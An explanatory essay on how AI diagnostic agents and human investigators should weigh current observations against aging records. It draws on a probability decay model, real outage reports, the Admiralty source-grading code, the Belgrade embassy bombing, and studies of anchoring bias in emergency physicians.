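# How AI agents should weigh current observations against old evidence when diagnosing systems

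## Why evidence about a changing system loses value with age

Root cause analysis is the search for the condition that set off a failure, as opposed to the symptoms of that failure. Engineers who run large online services do this work under time pressure, and they now share part of it with AI agents. Both use two kinds of evidence. Live evidence is any observation of the system made during the current investigation. Historical evidence is anything recorded before the investigation began, including old logs, stored notes, reports of past incidents, and runbooks, which are written procedures for handling known problems.

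Because the system keeps changing, a log entry from last week may be stale, meaning that it was true when written but no longer describes the system. The same entry may also contain the best available information about how the system fails. An investigator who trusts every old record will chase faults that somebody fixed days ago, but ignoring old records altogether means spending time rediscovering what colleagues already know.

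### A service, an alert and an agent

A modern online service consists of many small programs that call one another over a network. A shop might have one program for its catalogue, another for the checkout and a third for payments. The hosting platform might run several copies of each, starting, moving and stopping them as the load changes. The programs emit telemetry, including logs (dated entries about single events), metrics (numbers sampled at intervals, such as memory use) and request traces (records that follow one customer's request through every program that handled it). When a metric crosses a limit, monitoring software raises an alert.

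An alert usually fires several steps along the chain of causes from the original fault. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated operations, gives the example of a new release of a payment program that stores objects in a cache without limit. Memory fills up, and the program stalls while it tries to reclaim space. Payment calls slow down, so the checkout program retries them, and the retries add traffic until latency exceeds its target and the alert fires. Restarting a copy of the payment program would lower latency for a while but leave the fault in place. The survey defines the root cause as the earliest link in the chain that an operator could have done something about, which in this case is the release.

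An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop. After receiving an alert, it queries telemetry, revises its list of candidate causes and picks the next query, until it names a cause or hands the case to a person. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised a human, six chose their own queries but could not change the service, and two could alter the running service within tight limits. In most cases, the agent produces a diagnosis and someone else acts on it.

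Agents find this harder than many other tasks. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues at IBM (2026) observe that agents do well when the environment is mostly static and the necessary information fits into the text a model can take in at once. Neither is true during an incident. When the researchers reordered an agent's investigation so that it followed the paths from symptoms to causes first, without adding any information, the rate at which the agent was right in most of its runs improved by 14 to 70%, depending on the model. Before the change, the agent had kept wrong early beliefs despite later evidence, much as people adjust too little from a starting belief, which psychologists call anchoring. The models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the newest, so the size of the effect may have changed.

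Suppose an agent starts investigating the payment alert at 14:00. A memory reading that it requests at 14:03 is live evidence. A note from March that the payment database had run out of connections is historical evidence, and so is a log entry from 13:40, although it is only 23 minutes older than the memory reading. The dividing line is the start of the investigation, because the agent inherited anything recorded earlier rather than checking it for itself.

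### Two clocks

A record's age depends on whether you count from its observation time, when a person or program saw the fact hold, or its record time, when a person or program wrote it down.

OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, a common standard for logs, separates observation time from record time. Its Timestamp field gives the time at which an event occurred by the clock of its source, and its ObservedTimestamp field gives the time at which the collecting software received it. Despite its name, ObservedTimestamp corresponds to record time as defined here, while Timestamp is close to observation time. The two values are typically equal for logs that originate in OpenTelemetry's own software, but they can differ for logs from elsewhere. If a payment server loses its network link at 13:00, logs a failed disk write at 13:05 and delivers the entry at 13:55, once the link is back, the observation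 time is 13:05 and the record time is 13:55.

In OpenTelemetry, Timestamp records when an event occurred, but the field is optional because the source's time may be unknown. For software that can handle only one date, OpenTelemetry recommends using Timestamp if it exists and otherwise ObservedTimestamp, which records when the event was collected. This is a reasonable fallback, but an agent reading the result could mistake a fifty-minute-old disk failure for a new one. An agent could misread written notes in the same way, because a report that an engineer files on Friday may describe the configuration as it was on Monday.

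### What old evidence is good for

An agent has reason to look at a system's history because a working system tends to keep working until an external force acts on it, such as a configuration change or a shift in the type of load, according to *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering. Asking what touched the system last is therefore a productive way to start. The same book's *Introduction* attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. That figure is ten years old and comes from one company, so it supports checking for recent changes more than it supports any exact probability. The last change nearly always came before the alert, so the record of it is historical evidence, and live measurements alone will seldom reveal it.

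The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 fits this pattern. At 11:05, engineers at the company, which carries traffic for many websites, changed the access permissions on a database, and the first errors on customer traffic appeared at 11:28. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the change made a routine query return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of a configuration file and pushed it past a limit in the software that routes traffic. The team was not confident that this file was the trigger until 13:37. When the errors began, a list of the previous hour's changes would have included the permissions change, though presumably among many others.

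Looking for the most recent change can also mislead, because that change may only have exposed an older fault. In November 2026 Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reported that the outage followed a routine rerouting of user traffic on 11 November, and that the bug behind it had been in the company's data centres since July. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), which dates the outage to 12 November, names three coinciding conditions: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the servers that handle Exchange email, and North American use was at its peak. Together these conditions were within normal operating limits and would have done no harm without a latent defect in Windows. An investigator who stopped at the most recent change would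 have found the trigger but left the root cause in place, where it could have caused another outage the next time use was high.

Old measurements also serve as a baseline. Google's troubleshooting chapter gives a simplified example in which an application's latency rose nearly tenfold. One developer noticed that the rise coincided with an increase in a particular database call, which suggested a missing index. Then the engineers found that requests for images, which never touch that database, were also slow. Graphs from a few days earlier showed that these requests had been much faster. Current measurements alone could not have shown that this slowness was new, which ruled out the missing index as the explanation. The actual cause was a long-standing bug in the application's access control. A security scan, which did not appear among the recent deployments, had triggered the bug and created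 thousands of unnecessary entries within half an hour. The application then had to check those entries on every request.

Finally, failures recur. *TSG Suggester* (2026), a paper about a tool that recommends troubleshooting guides, argues that a large share of cloud incidents are repeats for which a correct procedure already exists and only needs to be found. Zhao and colleagues point out that recognising a known failure also takes less work than diagnosing it from scratch. Google reported that engineers with a prepared playbook repaired faults roughly three times as fast as engineers who improvised. These benefits depend on the procedure still fitting the system. A past remedy can become unsafe once the system has changed, so Zhao and colleagues want an agent's memory to track the scope and freshness of whatever it retrieves.

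### The arithmetic of decay

A simple model gives a usable estimate of how quickly a record loses its value. In this model, a part is either working or faulty. While it works, it fails at an average rate of λ failures per hour. While it is faulty, engineers or automatic processes repair it at an average rate μ. If someone saw the part faulty a time t ago and nobody has looked since, the model gives the chance that it is faulty now.

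If p is that chance, the possible repair of a faulty part lowers it at the rate μp, and the possible failure of a working part raises it at the rate λ(1−p). The two rates balance when p equals λ/(λ+μ). This value, written π here, is the long-run share of time that the part spends faulty, and it is the estimate one would make with no record.

When p is above π, repairs outweigh failures and p sinks. Subtracting one flow from the other shows that p sinks at the rate (λ+μ)(p−π), so the gap between p and π closes at a speed proportional to its own size. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to itself shrinks exponentially. At the moment of the observation p was 1 and the gap was 1−π. After a time t the gap is (1−π)e^(−(λ+μ)t), and adding π back gives the result:

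chance faulty now = π + (1−π)e^(−(λ+μ)t)

The formula allows for a part that recovered and then failed again, but it assumes that the original observation was certain. If that observation was uncertain, the starting gap is smaller. How far to believe the original record is a separate judgement, for which intelligence agencies use grading scales.

Suppose the part fails once per 100 hours of work and repairs take 30 minutes on average, so that λ is 0.01 and μ is 2 per hour. Then π is about 0.5%. Five minutes after someone saw the fault, the chance that it is still present is about 85%. After an hour the chance is 14%, and after three hours it is barely above the 0.5% that holds for a part with no record. If an agent counts from when the fault was recorded rather than when it was seen, and so takes an hour-old fault for a five-minute-old one, it will put the chance at 85% instead of 14%.

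An agent can usually get a better estimate by checking the system than by calculating from old evidence. Suppose it runs a health check that gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether the part is working or faulty. A working part is 19 times as likely to pass as a faulty one (95% against 5%), so a pass divides the odds of a fault by 19 and a failure multiplies them by 19. After a pass, an 85% chance of a fault (odds of about 5.5 to 1) drops to 22.5% (0.29 to 1), and the 14% chance that remained after an hour drops to 0.8%.

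| Last sighting of the fault | Chance faulty, no new check | After a passed check | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes ago | 85% | 22.5% | 99% |
| 30 minutes ago | 37% | 3% | 92% |
| 1 hour ago | 14% | 0.8% | 75% |
| 3 hours ago | 0.7% | 0.04% | 12% |
| No record | 0.5% | 0.03% | 9% |

When a part passes one check five minutes after a fault was observed, it is still broken more than one time in five, so a careful agent would test it again using a different method. An hour after the fault, the same result is nearly conclusive evidence that the part works.

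As the column for failed checks shows, a failed check with no record of trouble means only a 9% chance of a real fault, because faults are rare and the check gives a false alarm one time in twenty. If a fault was seen an hour earlier, the same result means a 75% chance. The old sighting alone would mean only a 14% chance. It is weak evidence about the present, but it still turns a probable false alarm into a probable fault. That is a good reason to weigh old records rather than delete them after an hour.

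Other facts change far more slowly. Suppose the payment program switches databases once every three years on average. The chance that it hasn't switched since a record was made t years ago is e^(−t/3). For a six-month-old record, that is about 85%, the same as for the five-minute-old fault, because five minutes is a sixth of the average repair time and six months is a sixth of three years. A record's currency, the likelihood that it still holds, therefore depends on its age relative to the average time between changes.

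A single document can therefore contain both outdated and useful evidence. If an incident report from six months ago records that the payment database had no free connections at 14:10, that reading is almost no evidence about the database's state this afternoon. The report's description of how the payment program opens connections is probably still correct, unless someone has rewritten that code. Its explanation that running out of connections causes timeouts in the checkout may hold for as long as the two programs communicate. A rule that discards every document older than 30 days would remove the useful parts along with the old reading, while a search tool that ranks by similarity alone would return the 14:10 reading as readily as the explanation of the timeouts.

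### Where the model breaks down

The formula needs two rates, and people rarely know them. A part that failed twice last year could, within ordinary statistical error, have a true failure rate anywhere from one in four years to seven a year. Repair times matter even more in the example above. If repairs took two hours on average rather than 30 minutes, the chance that an hour-old fault persists would be 61% instead of 14%. The model also treats a part that has been broken for an hour as equally likely to recover in the next minute as one that just broke. In practice, some faults clear with a quick restart and others take all day, so a fault that has already lasted longer than a quick fix takes is probably one of the slower ones.

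A larger difficulty is that the rates change suddenly. If most outages come from changes to a live system, failures cluster around deployments, and a record made ten minutes ago, just before a deployment, may be worth less than a ten-day-old record of a system that hasn't changed since. No single value of λ or μ describes the Cloudflare outage, for example. A program regenerated the configuration file behind the outage every five minutes by querying a cluster of database machines, which engineers were gradually updating. The file was bad only when the query ran on an updated machine, so the whole network would fail, recover and fail again, and a reading from one five-minute cycle did not reliably predict the next. Once every machine had the update, every new file was bad and the network stayed down, so readings taken after that stayed accurate for longer.

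The oscillation also confused the people watching it, since systems don't usually recover by themselves from an internal error. Prince describes how the team suspected an attack. There had been a recent run of very large ones, and the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. The live readings were accurate, but the team misinterpreted them because the outage resembled a recent attack.

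Live readings can also be wrong. During the Amazon Web Services disruption of 19 and 20 October 2025, the software that tests the health of load balancers (machines that spread traffic over many servers) reported failures on working equipment. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that the software had brought new servers into use before their network settings had fully reached them. Results flipped between failing and healthy, so automatic processes took sound equipment out of service and then put it back. The flipping also increased the load on the checking software, which delayed further checks. Engineers restored the missing capacity by switching off the automatic response.

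In the worked example, the 95% check's errors are independent of one another, so a second pass would cut the remaining 22.5% to about 1.5%. Real checks tend to repeat the same errors. Google gives the case of an engineer who cannot reach a database from a workstation because a firewall admits only certain addresses, while the application's own server can reach it. Ten more attempts from the workstation would add no information, but a test from the application's server would.

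Live evidence also ages during an investigation. Zhao and colleagues note that an operational method relies on a history of observations rather than direct access to a service's state, and that some observations arrive too late for the decisions they were needed for. Cloudflare's engineers stopped the bad files almost three hours after manual investigation began. At the repair rate in the worked example, a fault seen in the first minutes of such an investigation would be almost no evidence of the part's state by the end.

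The AWS disruption began with a lapse of this kind inside an automatic process, on a much shorter timescale. Several copies of a program kept a database service's network addresses up to date by applying numbered plans. Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force. One copy made this check, ran into unusual delays, and was still applying its plan when another copy finished applying a much newer one. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when made but, as AWS put it, "was stale by this time", and the copy did not repeat it before writing. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed every address for the service in that region.

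## How intelligence agencies grade sources, reports and their age

A record can go out of date, as the check in the AWS disruption did, or be wrong from the start, so an agent that finds an old error log has to judge whether the entry was true when it was written and whether it still holds. Intelligence agencies face the same problem when an informant's report reaches them late. Since the Second World War, many of them have graded reports with a letter for the source and a digit for the content. The grade doesn't cover the information's age, which US agencies include in written descriptions of their sources.

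### The Admiralty code

The grade is named after the British Admiralty, the government department that ran the Royal Navy. Its Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War, and Ewen Montagu, who served there, credited the idea to the division's director, John Godfrey. NATO later adopted it. *The Admiralty Code* (Hanson, 2015) reports that many police departments also use it.

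The letter stands for source reliability, which is how far analysts can trust a source, judging from its record and its access to the facts. The digit stands for information credibility, which is how likely a particular report is to be true, judging from its content and from other evidence. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, gives the definitions, which in shortened form are:

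| Letter | Source reliability | Digit | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, and a record of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed: independent sources confirm it, and it fits other information |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, and mostly valid information so far | 2 | Probably true: no confirmation, but it fits other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, but valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true: no confirmation, and it agrees with some other information |
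| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, but valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible, but there is no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a record of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Nobody has a basis for judging the source | 6 | Nobody has a basis for judging the report |

Under NATO doctrine, graders should assess the source's reliability (the letter) and the information's credibility (the digit) independently, because a source with an excellent record can pass on a mistake and a known liar can tell the truth. If a grader bases the digit on the letter, the digit gives the reader no additional information.

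A report marked B2 comes from a source with a good record and fits what the analysts already know, but nobody has confirmed it. Pangearesearch points out in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* that an analyst learns all of this before reading the report. A C4 report comes from a source that has been right before but raises some doubts, and its claim is possible, though there is nothing to compare it with. The natural response is to look for more evidence. An F1 report comes from a source without a track record, but independent sources confirm its claim. A reader can often rely on it more than on an unconfirmed report from an established source, because F means only that nobody can judge the source. F does not rank below E, just as 6 does not rank below 5.

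Hanson finds the grades hardest to use when the letter is good and the digit is bad, or the reverse. E2, for example, marks a plausible claim from a source that has proved untrustworthy, and Hanson suggests asking why the source is offering it. B5 marks a very surprising claim from a normally reliable source. Hanson would keep an open mind about it and regrade it when more information arrives.

### What the grade leaves out

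According to SANS, a company that trains computer-security staff, the Admiralty often received reports of the same observation weeks or months apart and wanted a standard way to compare them. But neither character of the grade gives the date of the observation. Analysts can work out a report's age from its date, but they still have to judge how that age affects the claim.

Leaving out time can also distort the code's two grades. Suppose a B source correctly reports that a ship is in port, and the ship sails the next day. A week later, an analyst compares the report with a photograph of an empty berth and marks it 5, because other information contradicts it. The definition of 5 doesn't distinguish a false report from an outdated one. Hanson adds that a B source might have to drop to C after a few more B5 errors. An analyst who counted outdated reports as errors would mark down a source that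 had been right every time. The same could happen to a logging program whose error messages describe faults that engineers have since repaired.

Some reports stay current as they age. Hanson's main example is the Australian cruiser HMAS *Sydney*, which disappeared in November 1941. The only witnesses were sailors from the German ship that had fought it. Hanson would rate them D or E, because their interrogators had threatened them with war crimes charges, which gave them a motive to lie. Two of their central claims also seemed incredible, and for decades searchers looked for the wrecks far from the position the German captain had given. In 2008 an expedition found both ships close to that position. The captain's statement was 66 years old by then, but it had lost no currency, because the wrecks had not moved.

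US agencies describe the age of information in words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets their common rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Under these rules, analysts describe the factors that affect the quality and credibility of their sources, which can include "age and continued currency of information". They should also note causes of uncertainty, including the currency of information, and explain how each affects their conclusions. Earlier judgments should not unduly constrain an analyst when new developments call for a change, and a new product should state whether its main judgments differ from those already published.

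ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), the companion rules on citing sources, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source. The endnote gives the originator, a title, a date of issue and an identifier that lets a reader find the document. Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. They add a source descriptor, a short account of the source's strengths and weaknesses, when those qualities bear on a particular judgment or when the information dates from a significantly different time than the publication. For example, an engineer's Friday report on Monday's configuration would need a descriptor because of the time gap.

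ODNI also encourages a summary of all the sources, including which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. If a source can change or vanish, as a web page or a phone call can, the agency has to keep a record of it for at least a year. A diagnostic agent would also benefit from keeping records, because the result of a live query may be impossible to reproduce a few minutes later, and a person reviewing the diagnosis will want to see what the agent saw.

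### How consistently people grade

The evidence that people can use the Admiralty code as NATO intends is weak. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the ratings that US Army personnel gave to reports during field exercises. Fewer than half of the reports had ratings. Icard gives the counts for 695 pairs of letters and digits. In 608 (87%), the letter and digit held the same place on their scales, as in A1, B2 or C3, and 518 of these were B2. The source had the better grade in 75 cases and the content in 12. Of the 36 codes, 21 never appeared.

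Reliable sources do tend to send true reports, so matching grades are not in themselves a mistake. Samet (1975) argues in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* that when an analyst knows nothing else about a report, the source's reliability is the best estimate of the report's truth. But when three quarters of all ratings are B2, the grade can do little to separate good reports from bad ones. In a follow-on study by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course gave ratings that differed from the instructors' answers about 15% of the time for the letter and about 49% of the time for the digit. Giving the officers a flow diagram of simple questions did not help.

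Samet, at the US Army Research Institute, tested how officers interpret grades that someone else has assigned. The participants were 37 captains near the end of an intelligence course, who did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet had excluded another 12 because their answers were incoherent, so the results may overstate how well the average officer does. In one task, Samet told the captains that a computer fault had deleted half of each grade and asked them to estimate how likely each possible value of the missing half was. Ten captains answered as if the two scales were independent, so that the surviving half gave no information about the missing one. The other 27 expected the two halves to match. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said that they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

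Another task presented two reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp. One had the better letter and the other the better digit, as with A3 and C1. The captains sided with the better digit 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Samet also had them estimate the probability that a report with a given grade was true. The averages were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
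| 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

A drop of one digit lowered the estimate about as much as a drop of two letters. The captains largely agreed on the order of the 25 grades, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between any two of them (1 would be perfect agreement). They agreed much less on the probabilities. Individual estimates ran from 40% to 80% for a report marked only "possibly true", and also for one marked only "fairly reliable". A reader can therefore use the grades to tell which of two reports is stronger, but not how likely either is to be true.

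Later work suggests that the balance between source and content depends on what people are judging. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, showed grades without any report to 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. The analysts thought E1 information was more likely to be accurate than A5 information, which agrees with Samet. Their judgements of accuracy did not differ significantly for the less extreme pairs, A3 against C1 and C5 against E3. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they favoured the better source in all three pairs. The public's answers were broadly similar, so experience in intelligence may matter little here, although only 62% of the analysts said they knew the scales.

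Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) asked 57 people to judge the same codes twice, and concluded that people judge more consistently when the letter and digit agree. Kelly and colleagues, who include Mandel, later found that this result depended on the scoring method, which favoured judgments near the ends of the scale. With a different method, people were most consistent on codes whose letter and digit partly agreed, such as A3. It is still unclear whether a conflict such as A5 makes people's judgments less consistent.

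Even with written standards, people can disagree about whether an analyst has met them. Marcoci and colleagues (2019), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, examined whether the ICD 203 standards can measure the quality of reasoning in a report. They used constrained problems, which contain all the information needed to solve them, so that there was a standard for a good answer. Kelly and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that formal intelligence procedures give unreliable results. Outsiders also have trouble checking the official ratings because, according to van Gelder (2019) in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, the document that describes ODNI's rating scale does not appear to be public.

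### Several databases, one old address

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed people there. The official explanation comes mainly from *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), testimony to Congress by the head of the CIA at the time. He said the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. Intelligence officers had its street address but needed coordinates. They consulted maps from 1989, 1996 and 1997, none of which marked the headquarters or showed the embassy at its current site. One officer then estimated the position with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate location, and picked the embassy building, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

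The military had a safeguard against this kind of error. Reviewers searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected buildings near the proposed target. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away, so the search did not flag it. Reviewers also compared the coordinates on the target sheet with coordinates that an analyst had already entered in a database. Tenet called this a "circular process" that could not uncover the original mistake.

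Better evidence of the embassy's location existed. US officials had visited the embassy at its new site, and a 1997 report gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases, whose compilers concentrated on military targets and gave embassies little attention. Hamre (1999), the deputy defence secretary, added in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that the target folder did not show how the analyst had located the building. He thought senior officers would have questioned the method if they had known about it.

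The date on the newest map was also misleading. USINFO's *Transcript* of a Pentagon briefing three days after the bombing quotes an intelligence official who said that the 1997 map placed the embassy where it had been listed in 1992. Anyone who judged the map by its publication date would have mistaken information at least five years old for recent information. All of this is the American account, and Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that China would not accept the American apology.

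Several databases giving the same address justify a 1 on the credibility scale only if they are independent sources. Tenet did not explain how each database got the address. If the compilers copied it from one another or from a common list, all the entries rested on a single observation. Even if each compiler had checked the address separately before 1996, their agreement would show only where the embassy was at that time, not whether it had since moved.

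A second record adds evidence only if it is more than a copy of the first. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an embassy is still at its listed address and starts with even odds. Each record is right 80% of the time, so a record showing the listed address is four times as likely if the embassy is still there as if it has moved (80% against 20%). One such record raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, independent record multiplies them by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. A copy of the first record would agree with it whether or not the embassy had moved, so it leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

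The analyst often cannot tell whether the second record is a copy. Suppose there is an even chance that it is. If the embassy is still there, the probability that the second record agrees with the first is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, because it either copies the first or reaches the same answer independently. If the embassy has moved, that probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, raising them from 4 to 1 (80%) to 6 to 1 (86%). An independent record would have raised the probability to 94%, so the even chance of copying removes more than half of the rise.

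Samet had already asked whether a grade of 1 means anything when a few sources confirm each other by repeating the same improbable item. People do not seem to correct for such repetition unprompted. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) studied analysis of competing hypotheses, a method in which an analyst scores each piece of evidence against every explanation. Its users tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and making the redundancy more obvious strengthened this tendency.

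Computer systems create such copies automatically. A payment program logs a failed disk write, and monitoring software turns the log entry into an alert. An engineer quotes the alert in a ticket, and an agent later stores a summary of the ticket in its notes. A search for disk faults then returns four documents that all rest on one observation. An agent should trace them back to the original log entry and count the observation once, much as analysts cite the most original source under ICD 206. A separate measurement of the disk would count as corroboration, provided that it dates from the period in question.

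### A three-part grade for diagnosis

The scheme below is an illustration with invented evidence, not an established standard. It keeps the Admiralty letter and digit and adds a grade for currency. Currency is high if a claim is at least 80% likely to still hold, medium if the chance is between 20% and 80%, and low if it is below 20%. If nobody can say how fast such facts change, the grade is "unknown". The percentages come from the decay formula in the previous section.

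The payment service provides another example. An investigation starts at 14:00, and at 14:03 the agent runs a health probe, which the payment program answers normally. The agent also finds an error log from 13:03 in which the program reported running out of memory. A search of past incidents returns an eight-month-old report about a similar slowdown, in which the program had used up its database connections.

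| Evidence | Claim | Source | Content | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health probe, now | The payment program answers requests | B | 2 | High |
| Error log, one hour old | The program ran out of memory | B | 1 | Low (14%) |
| Incident report, eight months old | The database had no free connections | C | 1 | Low (under 1%) |
| Same report | The program may open at most 50 connections | C | 2 | Medium (26%) |
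| Same report | Running out of connections makes the checkout time out | C | 3 | High (80%) |

The probe gets a B because it gives a wrong answer about one time in twenty. Its result gets a 2 because it fits other live readings but no independent check has confirmed it. The logging program also has a good record and gets a B. Its message gets a 1 because a memory graph collected by separate software shows the same event at 13:03. The message's currency is low because repairs in this example take 30 minutes on average, which leaves a 14% chance that an hour-old fault persists. The log and the probe can both be right because they describe different times, but without the currency grade the agent might treat them as contradictory and mark one of them down.

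The claims in the incident report go out of date at different rates, so each gets its own grade. The source gets a C for every claim because earlier reports from the same team were right about what had happened but sometimes wrong about the cause. Archived metrics confirm that the database had no free connections on that day, so that claim gets a 1. If engineers change the connection limit every six months on average, the chance that it has stayed the same for eight months is 26%. If the link between connections and timeouts changes once every three years, the chance that it still holds is 80%.

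That link is also the engineer's interpretation, whereas the connection count was a measurement. ICD 203 requires analysts to separate these two kinds of statement, and an agent should do the same when it reads an incident report. The explanation gets only a 3 here because other evidence partly supports it but nobody has confirmed it.

Separate grades help the agent choose its next query. The error log is well confirmed but probably out of date, so the agent should read the program's memory use now. The explanation in the incident report probably still applies to the design but may never have been right. The agent can start by counting the open connections, and if plenty are free, the explanation does not fit today's fault. A single score for each item might rate the log and the explanation as equally middling, and the agent could not tell from the scores which measurement would help.

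### Where the grades can mislead

Letters and digits are ranks, so an agent cannot multiply them to get a probability. Converting each rank to a percentage first does not help, as Samet's figures show. The captains put a report marked only B at 73% and a report marked only 2 at 79%. The product is 58%, but they put a report marked B2 at 81%. The gap is wider for E1, where the product is 17% and the captains' estimate was 75%. They had good reason not to multiply, because the letter and the digit are both evidence about whether the report is true, and multiplication is for conditions that must all be met.

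An old claim usually holds now only if it was true when recorded and nothing has changed since. Army captains guessed that a C2 battlefield report had a 74% chance of being true. If a claim had that chance of being true when recorded and a 26% chance of having lasted, the chance that it holds now is about 19%, ignoring the possibility that it was false at first and has since become true. To use a figure like the captains' 74% for telemetry, an operator would have to count how often past C2 claims about the system had turned out to be right.

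A report from a source with a good letter grade can still go out of date. Before 1996, an official directory with the Chinese embassy's address could have earned an A1, and its quality would have made the old address more convincing after the embassy moved. Reliability also varies by subject. The databases in the Belgrade case were built for military targets, so a good record on those would have been little evidence of accuracy about embassies. Samet suggested rating a frequently used source separately for each kind of information it provides. For a monitoring program, that could mean one letter for its memory readings and another for its health checks, which can fail in different ways.

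Grades can also look more precise than they are. With four levels of currency, the three-part scheme has 144 possible combinations, but the Army graders never used more than 15 of the 36 they already had. Icard cites studies in which people tended to group such verbal scales into three levels, so a coarser scale might lose little. Icard proposes a formal logic in which the content's credibility sets the starting grade and the source's reliability only adjusts it, which is closer to what officers do in practice. Samet preferred a single number for the likelihood that a report is true. Such numbers can be tested, since about 70% of the reports rated at 70% should turn out to be true, but Samet expected formidable problems in getting raters to meet that standard. A single number also wouldn't show whether the doubt comes from the source, the content or the report's age.

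As of December 2026, no published test appears to have examined whether language models can assign Admiralty grades or reason from them correctly. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of language models that work with publicly available information, describes early systems that sorted documents, extracted names and summarised threat reports. The closest experiment, in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), asked language models to classify news outlets by reliability, without examples or a definition, and compared their ratings and explanations with structured human evaluations. That task resembles choosing the letter, but the models did not separately grade individual reports or their age. Other experiments, such as the Memory Trust Gap experiment, have studied how models respond to simpler labels for source and date. Nobody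 seems to have repeated Samet's test of the missing half-grade with a language model, so we don't know whether an agent would keep the letter and the digit separate any better than the captains did.

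## Anchoring on a known cause: emergency physicians and language models

Grading evidence helps only if the investigator is still looking at it, and someone who already has an explanation may stop looking. A cause that has produced the same symptoms many times before deserves some trust, so it is hard to tell the sound use of experience from anchoring on a starting belief. Researchers have tried to separate the two using a large set of cases from hospital records.

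### One line in a triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied patients with congestive heart failure who came to an emergency department short of breath. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can collect in the lungs, so a flare-up is an obvious explanation for breathlessness. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a lung artery, is a rarer and very dangerous cause. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse briefly recorded the reason for the visit. Some entries gave only the symptom, while others added the known disease, as in "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure).

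The sample was 108,019 visits to 104 facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. The nurse's entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of them. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the results were:

| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Physician tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
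| Physician ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the entry mentioned heart failure, physicians tested for a clot about a third less often and took 15 minutes longer when they did test. Yet these patients were about as likely as the others to be diagnosed with a clot within a month. Emergency physicians found roughly one in five of those clots when the entry gave only the symptom, and one in fifteen when it also mentioned heart failure.

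The drop in testing is much better established than the size of the drop in early diagnosis, which rests on very few cases. The mention appeared in about 4,400 visits. Before adjustment, physicians tested for a clot in about 360 of these visits, compared with about 590 expected at the other group's rate. They diagnosed a clot in the department in only about two, compared with about 11 expected at the other group's rate. Ly and colleagues also could not say whether the delays led to other harm, and they think anchoring explains only a small part of all delayed diagnoses of clots.

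### When a known condition is good evidence

Heart failure causes breathlessness, so physicians are right to treat breathlessness as weaker evidence of a clot in a patient with heart failure than in one with no other reason to be short of breath. But every patient in the sample had heart failure, whether or not the nurse mentioned it. The mention mostly repeated what was already in the patient's record, much as a copied database entry repeats an earlier observation, so a physician who had already allowed for the disease should not have allowed for it again when the nurse mentioned it.

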